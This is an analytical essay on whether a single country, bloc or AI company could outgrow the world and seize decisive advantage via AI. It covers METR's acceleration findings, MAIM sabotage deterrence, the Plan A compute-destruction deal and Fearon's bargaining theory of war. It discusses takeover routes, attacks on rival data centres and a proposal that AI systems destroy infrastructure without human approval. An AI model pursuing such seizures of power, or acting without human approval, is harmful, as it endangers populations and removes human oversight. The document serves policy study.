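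A simple equation for this kind of growth is dY/dt = 0.1Y², where Y is output and t is time in years. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of 0.1Y, so an economy of size 1.2 starts out growing at 12 per cent a year and an economy of size 1.0 at 10 per cent. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t) after t years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
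| 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The two economies diverge mostly in the last two years. By year eight, the larger economy is growing at 300 per cent a year and the smaller one at 50 per cent. Four months later the equation makes the larger economy infinite, so it must stop being accurate before then. Shortages of energy, land or raw materials might slow growth in year six, when the larger economy is still only 1.7 times the size of the smaller one.

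Even while the ratio rises, the smaller economy is never more than 20 months behind. It takes 20 months to reach the larger one's starting size, and it reaches 30 exactly 20 months after the larger one did. If both then hit a limit at 30, they end up equal. Growth of this kind makes the leader far superior for a while, and it has to use that time if it wants its rule to last. Forethought suggests that it could take control of unclaimed resources, above all the sun's energy in space.

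### What could stop a country from outgrowing the rest

Trade is one obstacle to a single country pulling ahead, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded only with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size, which would grow three times as fast under the equation above. A country therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought considers it plausible that a country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

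No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip machinery. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, because every country's output would have fallen by the same proportion. If output were doubling every year or faster, recovering the lost output might take only a year or two. Such a country might also get better terms just by threatening to stop trading.

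Forethought takes the leakage of technology more seriously. A leader has to make discoveries, but its rivals can copy them, which helped Japan and then China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. If the two economies in the table shared all their technology, and their growth depended on it, both would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay at 1.2. Leaks could be extremely difficult to prevent. A rival that buys a robot can take it apart. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In Forethought's example, an American AI system instructs workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany.

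Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc trying to leave authoritarian countries behind, or from a small group that had seized power.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much less leakage, because once AI systems do all the research, no human researchers are left to defect or talk to spies. The commenter thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the world, given a head start of years or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a fair point about research secrets, but it applies much less to products that a country sells. Also, if AI research hit a limit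 before the slower work of building factories and robots was finished, other countries could develop AI nearly as good and still have years to catch up.

Potential members of a bloc might also fear setting a precedent. If a hundred people each controlled an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its members from breaking away.

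Forethought also considers a company that outgrows the rest of the world, which it thinks unlikely but surprisingly plausible. Suppose the company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion at the end of the nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AI matches human abilities, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later judged the faster doubling more plausible, because AI might by then have improved well beyond human abilities.

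All of these calculations leave out rivals who act before the gap opens. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough could catch it off guard. It also argues that even an early superintelligence would be unlikely to neutralise another country's nuclear weapons before that country intervened.

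### Could a slow takeoff still produce one ruler?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more, even when he assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who expect AI to progress gradually expect power to stay divided instead.

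Kokotajlo argued from military history that a great power with a thirty-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could have shot down planes built thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology. He also thought that a single project could keep secrets better than a whole economy, since leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

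Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 30 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If both start making discoveries ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to find those 90 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the project would have to hoard 900 ideas.

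He compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, which is why the smaller economy in the table stays 20 months behind. If most discoveries are public, it is as though a strong wind pushes both cars forward equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks.

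The correction weakens the case for a takeover by one company among many, since most of its progress would come from discoveries that everyone shares. It matters much less for a company that makes a large share of the discoveries itself. Kokotajlo suggested that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, whose forecast he had borrowed, thought that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but that a company could not. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example by lobbying.

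A commenter on the review pointed out that spying is partly social and might not speed up when research does, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He claimed only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely with AI than it was in the past.

### Evidence from late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, on well-specified tasks, the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

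METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

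Faster research at one company could widen its lead, or leave the race as close as before if its rivals speed up too. Suppose a developer's nearest rival needs six months to reach the developer's present level. If both double their pace, the rival needs only three. If only the leader doubles its pace, it makes two years' worth of progress in the next year while its rival makes one, and its lead grows from six months to eighteen. METR's finding is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but because METR studied only Anthropic, it is weak evidence that one developer is increasing its lead over the others.

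Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times. Developing new methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about twelvefold.

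If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A lead of a few months would then be a large part of the time needed to get there, as in Bostrom's example, and would favour a single winner. But if a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the rate of progress, as in the same calculation, computing power must be holding research back, and a rival with more chips could make up for weaker AI researchers.

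Unreleased models make leads harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it includes models that Anthropic uses internally. Comparisons of publicly available models, whether American and Chinese or closed and downloadable, could therefore miss part of the leader's advantage. Withholding models favours one actor, because rivals can't copy models they have no access to. But it also leaves every developer unsure whether it is ahead, which favours defence if leads are short.

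Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps rivals catch up. Forethought notes that any company that sells access to its AI exposes it to this kind of copying. Rivals can sometimes catch up without access. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved when the model did more computation before answering, and Forethought thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model.

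Companies can respond by keeping more to themselves. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that rivals could use its secrets and that it can still keep some of them, and a lead can grow under those conditions.

The American government is pursuing some policies that spread AI technology and others that restrict it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes a plan for American dominance that relies partly on exporting technology. Exports would earn money and influence, but they would also spread the technology that a country trying to outgrow the world would need to withhold. With its export controls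 on AI chips, the government gives up sales to keep rivals behind.

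## Could rivals stop one another from pulling ahead?

A leader that pulls ahead slowly enough gives its rivals time to respond. They could sabotage its AI projects, make themselves harder to attack, accept its promise not to use its advantage, or sign a deal that restrains everyone. Each option has advocates, most of whom are thinking of the United States and China.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals have a reason to act even if they doubt that the state can control its superintelligence,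 because it could dominate them if it kept control and endanger everyone if it lost control.

The threats escalate from spying on rivals' projects and secretly damaging training runs to open cyberattacks, then conventional strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that escalating in steps gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker learn whether milder measures are enough.

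The threat works only if each state can see roughly how far its rivals have got and can disrupt what their projects depend on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that both conditions hold today. The most advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to leave their projects vulnerable to sabotage and to add inspections over time.

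MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state acts. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that would survive one. A state following MAIM acts before its rival has the dangerous system, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike. Its threat can also deter even if the rival could never prove who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last forever, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

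### Would the threat work?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states should treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as grounds for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a state could approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack. It would also be hard to judge how close a state was to the line. When METR investigated Anthropic, it could only place the acceleration of AI research there within a wide range, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would probably have worse evidence, and its government might have to decide on that basis whether to start a conflict.

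Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Governments could also clarify their limits through regular talks. But MIRI points to a circular problem. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state may need those inspections to tell when to carry out the threat.

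Sabotage might also only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other, and both keep making progress, but more slowly. These games are a small sample and reflect their players' assumptions, but they illustrate an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. They argue that a state loses roughly as much by halting its own project as it would from sabotage, so it may as well keep going.

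Whether this objection holds depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed and how much it would harm the state. Suppose a state values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and a world in which nobody has superintelligence at 40. If successful sabotage also leaves it at 40, the state should try for superintelligence unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage leaves it at 30, because it has wasted its investment, the threat deters once sabotage is more than about 86 per cent likely to succeed. If wider attacks accompany the sabotage and leave the state at minus 60, a chance of about 38 per cent is enough. A less reliable threat can therefore deter if it is more severe, but severe threats are more dangerous to carry out.

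Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI projects. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Disabling a single huge project would take far fewer strikes, but an attacker would have to hit more targets if the leading country could quickly move its work elsewhere.

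A state could also hide its project or spread it over many sites, perhaps underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take money and time away from research, and that a state which hardened its project while refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. This is a good reply as long as training needs enormous data centres, but it would weaken if developers learned to train equally capable systems across many small data centres.

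Mazarr's most serious worry is that MAIM would encourage states to strike early. A state close to superintelligence might soon be able to block an attack, so its rivals would have to act before then, on uncertain intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed escalation steps would reduce it. They are right that states would fear a rival's breakthrough even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that announces it may attack research projects gives its rivals a new reason to hide theirs, which makes everyone's intelligence about those projects worse.

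### When restraint becomes the best choice

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma played once, economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that could come from an AI breakthrough, each of which intensifies competition. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

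These illustrative numbers, which are not Root's, show how the result can change. Racing here includes sabotaging the other side. If both sides hold back, each gets 6. A side that races alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 3. Each side that races also creates a shared danger, which lowers both sides' expected payoffs by the same amount. The table lists A's payoff first.

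| | No shared danger | Expected cost of 2.5 per racer | Expected cost of 4 per racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only A races | 8, 0 | 5.5, −2.5 | 4, −4 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | −5, −5 |
| Equilibrium | Both race | Both race, or both hold back | Both hold back |

With no shared danger, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Both race, even if each is confident that the other will hold back, because each gains by taking advantage of the other's restraint. When the expected cost of the danger is 4, each does better by holding back whatever the other does. At intermediate costs, each does better by matching the other. For example, if B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back and 5.5 by racing, but if B races, A gets minus 2.5 by holding back and minus 2 by racing. Both would then hold back, with no need for punishment, if each were confident that the other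 was doing so.

If each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe, restraint becomes a possible equilibrium when each racer adds a 10 per cent chance of one, and the only equilibrium above 15 per cent. If a side that races while the other holds back also gets a wonder weapon, worth 10 to its owner, and the other side loses 10, the two thresholds rise to 60 and 65 per cent. If the catastrophe were much worse and each side would lose 200, the thresholds with the weapon would fall to 6 and 6.5 per cent.

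Repeated rounds usually make restraint easier. With no shared danger and no wonder weapon, the threat of racing forever after a betrayal is enough to keep both sides from racing if the chance of another round is always at least 40 per cent. With the wonder weapon, the chance must be at least 80 per cent. If the weapon also removed the victim's ability to retaliate, the threat would not be enough even if another round were certain.

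The two governments might disagree about how much danger they share. If American leaders saw none and Chinese leaders put the expected harm at 4, the United States would race and China would hold back. An agreement might then depend less on trust than on whether the two governments came to agree about the danger.

### Protecting oneself and reassuring others

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, would rather make attacks less useful than threaten more of them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against weapons that rivals might develop with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster as AI develops, whatever course it takes, and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather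 than to win the race or slow it. Their reasoning is that rivals gain little by attacking an industry that can survive the attack, and that its owner has less reason to strike first out of fear.

Mazarr goes further and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine the promise with better intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and defences for society as a whole. He expects superintelligence to emerge over many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so neither side could gain total control at a single moment. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, and threatening a rival's data centres would not prevent those.

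Mazarr wants to conceal, disperse and harden AI projects, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues, under MAIM, want them to stay easy to disable. Someone who expects a slow and uneven path to superintelligence has good reason to prefer Mazarr's approach. But if one side could leap ahead in months, protecting data centres would also make it harder for rivals to stop that side. Either way, concealment makes rivals harder to reassure, because a rival that can't find the data centres can't tell whether they hold anything alarming.

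A state that everyone expected to win would find it hardest to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. A promise backed only by America's reputation might fail. If an aggressive president stood to gain much more from breaking the promise than they would lose in reputation, rivals would be foolish to rely on it. Even if one president made the promise sincerely, the next might want something different.

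Patell and Guest therefore also look for actions that would make such an attack very difficult or impossible for the United States, though the most effective ones may depend on technology that doesn't exist. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and changing who decides how the government uses its most powerful systems. A government promise might have to cover companies too. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

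Reassurance is easier when a state is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or who would get it first. Suppose China would start a preventive war if it put the chance of an American attack on its survival above 10 per cent. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to attack. The overall chance of attack is 12.5 per cent. Reassurance that cut only the last figure to 35 per cent would bring the total below 9 per cent and prevent the war. If China were certain that the United States was about to gain the advantage, the same reassurance would leave the chance at 35 per cent, still high enough for China to start the war.

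### Would nuclear deterrence survive superintelligence?

A leader that could disarm its rivals could ignore many of their threats. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Missile submarines are safe only while they are hard to find, and in a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times faster by 2030.

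The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another, because their rivals could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons, so the leading power might design a new sensor in an afternoon and still need years to install it across an ocean.

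Disarming a nuclear power also requires near perfection. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 600 warheads in an arsenal, an attacker would need a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one, if the results were independent. They might not be, since a single cyberattack that disabled the command system could stop every launch at once. But the attacker could hardly test such an attack in advance, and could lose several cities if it made a mistake.

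On this evidence, nuclear deterrence would probably survive the arrival of superintelligence, at least at first. The outcome is much harder to predict if a leader then spends ten or twenty years building new sensors and defences, especially if its rivals have no comparable AI to help them respond. Deterrence could also become less stable well before it failed. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two states might each believe they were stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to launch in a crisis. In the same Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before anyone knows who is ahead could be especially risky, and that faster development might improve stability by shortening that period.

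### A deal backed by destruction

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a more cooperative proposal in the form of a story. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent rapid intelligence explosions. Companies publish their AI research, dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. This course, called Plan A, would keep power divided by removing the secrecy and speed that a leader would need to pull ahead. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

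The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that China would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage this way.

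Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, defends this assumption in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if a secret project with so few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the main projects could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears hidden chips should fear an unrestricted race even more. This is a strong argument for having some deal, but it doesn't make the secret project harmless, because the main projects would be holding back under the deal while the secret one kept going.

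The number of chips would keep growing under the deal, which creates another problem. If a developer was a year away from superintelligence in 2029, it might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have so much more computing power. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this, and recommends using both:

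- New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country.
- The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each could then seize the other's sites without firing missiles at its homeland, and the staff would probably destroy the chips rather than surrender them.

The aim is to make destruction serious enough that neither side would do it lightly, but unlikely to start a world war. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

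Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether either side would go through with it. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors would have to detect a violation and leaders respond within that time.

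If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation usefully discourages attack in a nuclear standoff, but in Plan A it would discourage the enforcement that is supposed to hold the deal together. China would also fall further behind. In the story's 2040, it has a little over half as much computing power as the United States. After the destruction, each country would have only the chips it had kept in storage, and China would have just a tenth as much as the United States. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

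Forethought suggests either letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, or slowing the growth of computing power and letting software improve instead. An automatic response would be more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of both economies. Slower growth in computing power would leave less to destroy, but hidden projects could copy better software more easily than obtain chips. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A and leans toward starting with software.

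Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, when an American president and Xi Jinping disagree over a new training method, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critique also points out that experts would have to argue over whether an intelligence explosion had begun, whereas radar can detect missiles. A country that depended less on AI might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. A member of the Plan A team replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation even without formal procedures, and invited proposals for better ones.

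Other countries might not cooperate either. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others would bargain for their own interests, and that treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites is unrealistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks finding hosts would be one of the easier problems if the pay was good enough. Kokotajlo says any willing country would do. He now thinks the story might have been better if it had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to do the same.

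### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but they don't limit development or grant rights to inspect data centres.

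Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* describes two different accounts of the meeting. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

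## Why would capable actors fight when fighting is wasteful?

War destroys things that either side could have used, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or power the war would end in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could keep rational leaders from reaching such a deal. The question matters for AI because a superintelligence could presumably see the waste at least as clearly as human leaders can.

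### The deal that both sides prefer

Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 and B the rest. These splits form the bargaining range. It runs from A's chance of winning minus A's losses from fighting to A's chance of winning plus B's losses from fighting, so it widens as those losses grow.

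The range exists however unequal the two sides are, which undermines some familiar explanations of war. A strong power may expect to gain a great deal by fighting, but a rival that knows this should be willing to give up nearly as much without a fight. The lack of a world government doesn't explain war by itself either, because it leaves states free to settle as well as to attack.

Fearon assumed that each side acts as a unit, which leaves out leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He also assumed that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Under those assumptions, he found three obstacles to a deal: hidden information, promises that one side would later break, and prizes that nobody can divide. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) adds that these obstacles make war possible but not certain. Two crises with the same obstacles can end differently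 by chance.

Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an agenda for studying whether AI could remove these obstacles. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) examines each cause of war and concludes that even extremely capable systems might sometimes fight wars that all of them would rather have avoided.

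### Hidden information

Suppose A doesn't know how much a war would hurt B. The damage to B would be 0.1 if B is tough and 0.3 if B is weary. A could ask for 0.7, which B would accept in either case, or 0.9, which only a weary B would accept. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is weary, and war is worth 0.5 to A, asking for 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is more than 0.7, so A asks for 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is tough, because a weary B would make the same announcement.

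An actor can also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan, but revealing the plan would have helped Russia defeat it. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

AI systems might be able to prove things that governments can't. In Clifton's example, two systems make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and get back only the facts they need to reach a bargain. Sometimes being able to prove strength is enough to make actors reveal it. The strongest will want to prove their strength, the next strongest will then want to do the same to avoid being mistaken for weak actors, and eventually others will assume that any actor that stays silent is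 weak.

Early AI systems may be able to start a war well before they can inspect one another like this. Designing a more transparent system also takes time, and an actor in a close race may not be willing to fall behind. AI also gives rivals more to hide, such as their unreleased models. So AI will probably strengthen this cause of war before it weakens it.

### Promises that one side would later break

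A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose that, in the original example, A's chance of winning will soon fall permanently from 0.6 to 0.3. The bargaining range will then move from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.2 and 0.4. A can expect at most 0.4 later, while war now is worth 0.5. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 0.55 forever, but A knows that B will do better by demanding more once it is stronger. A may therefore attack to avoid having to accept a worse deal later, even though both sides agree about the odds and B has no plans to attack.

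B could try to pay in advance, by letting A have nearly everything until the balance shifts. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the shift happens. If war costs A a fraction c of everything at stake from then on, Fearon's condition for A to attack becomes

δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)

Here q₁ is B's chance of winning this year, q₂ is its chance next year, and δ is how much A values next year compared with this one. The condition assumes that B will later demand as much as it can get. Let δ be 0.95. If B's chance jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 within a year, the left side is 0.265 and the right side is 0.005, so A attacks. If B's chance instead rises by 0.025 a year for twelve years, the left side is never above 0.004 and the two powers can stay at peace. To keep that peace, B must still give A 97.5 per cent of the prize in the first year and 70 per cent in the last.

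A rapid shift in power is the clearest way in which AI could make war more likely. An intelligence explosion might compress a shift that would once have taken decades into a year or less, and the weaker side would have to decide quickly whether to fight. History gives the worry some support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious about 1914: he thought German fear of Russia's growing army made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

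An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. A will hold back only if a deal gives it at least 0.65, and B will hold back only if the deal gives A at most 0.6, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been this large, since the states of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. AI could create such an advantage if it enabled a disabling cyberattack that works only against an unprepared rival.

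Some concessions also strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. A transfer of AI technology could carry the same risk. Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. Chips can be transferred a few thousand at a time, so they may be fairly safe to bargain over. A file containing a superintelligent model would be much more dangerous, because it works only as a whole and might be decisive.

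AI could also make commitment problems less severe. Clifton describes two systems that jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither can later back out. But small improvements in credibility could increase conflict before larger ones reduced it. An actor whose threats become slightly more believable may make more of them, and some will fail, leaving it to carry them out.

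### Prizes that nobody can divide

If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, neither may fall within the bargaining range. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, and the throne could not be divided. Fearon thought such disputes rarely explain war, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. They could also, in principle, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

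Rivals can draw lots for a prize they can't divide, but this works only if the loser accepts the result, so most disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. The largest such prize is to be the singleton, which only one agency can be. But two powers that could bind themselves to an agreement might instead build a single system that pursued a mixture of their goals. If AI solves commitment problems, it will probably solve this one too.

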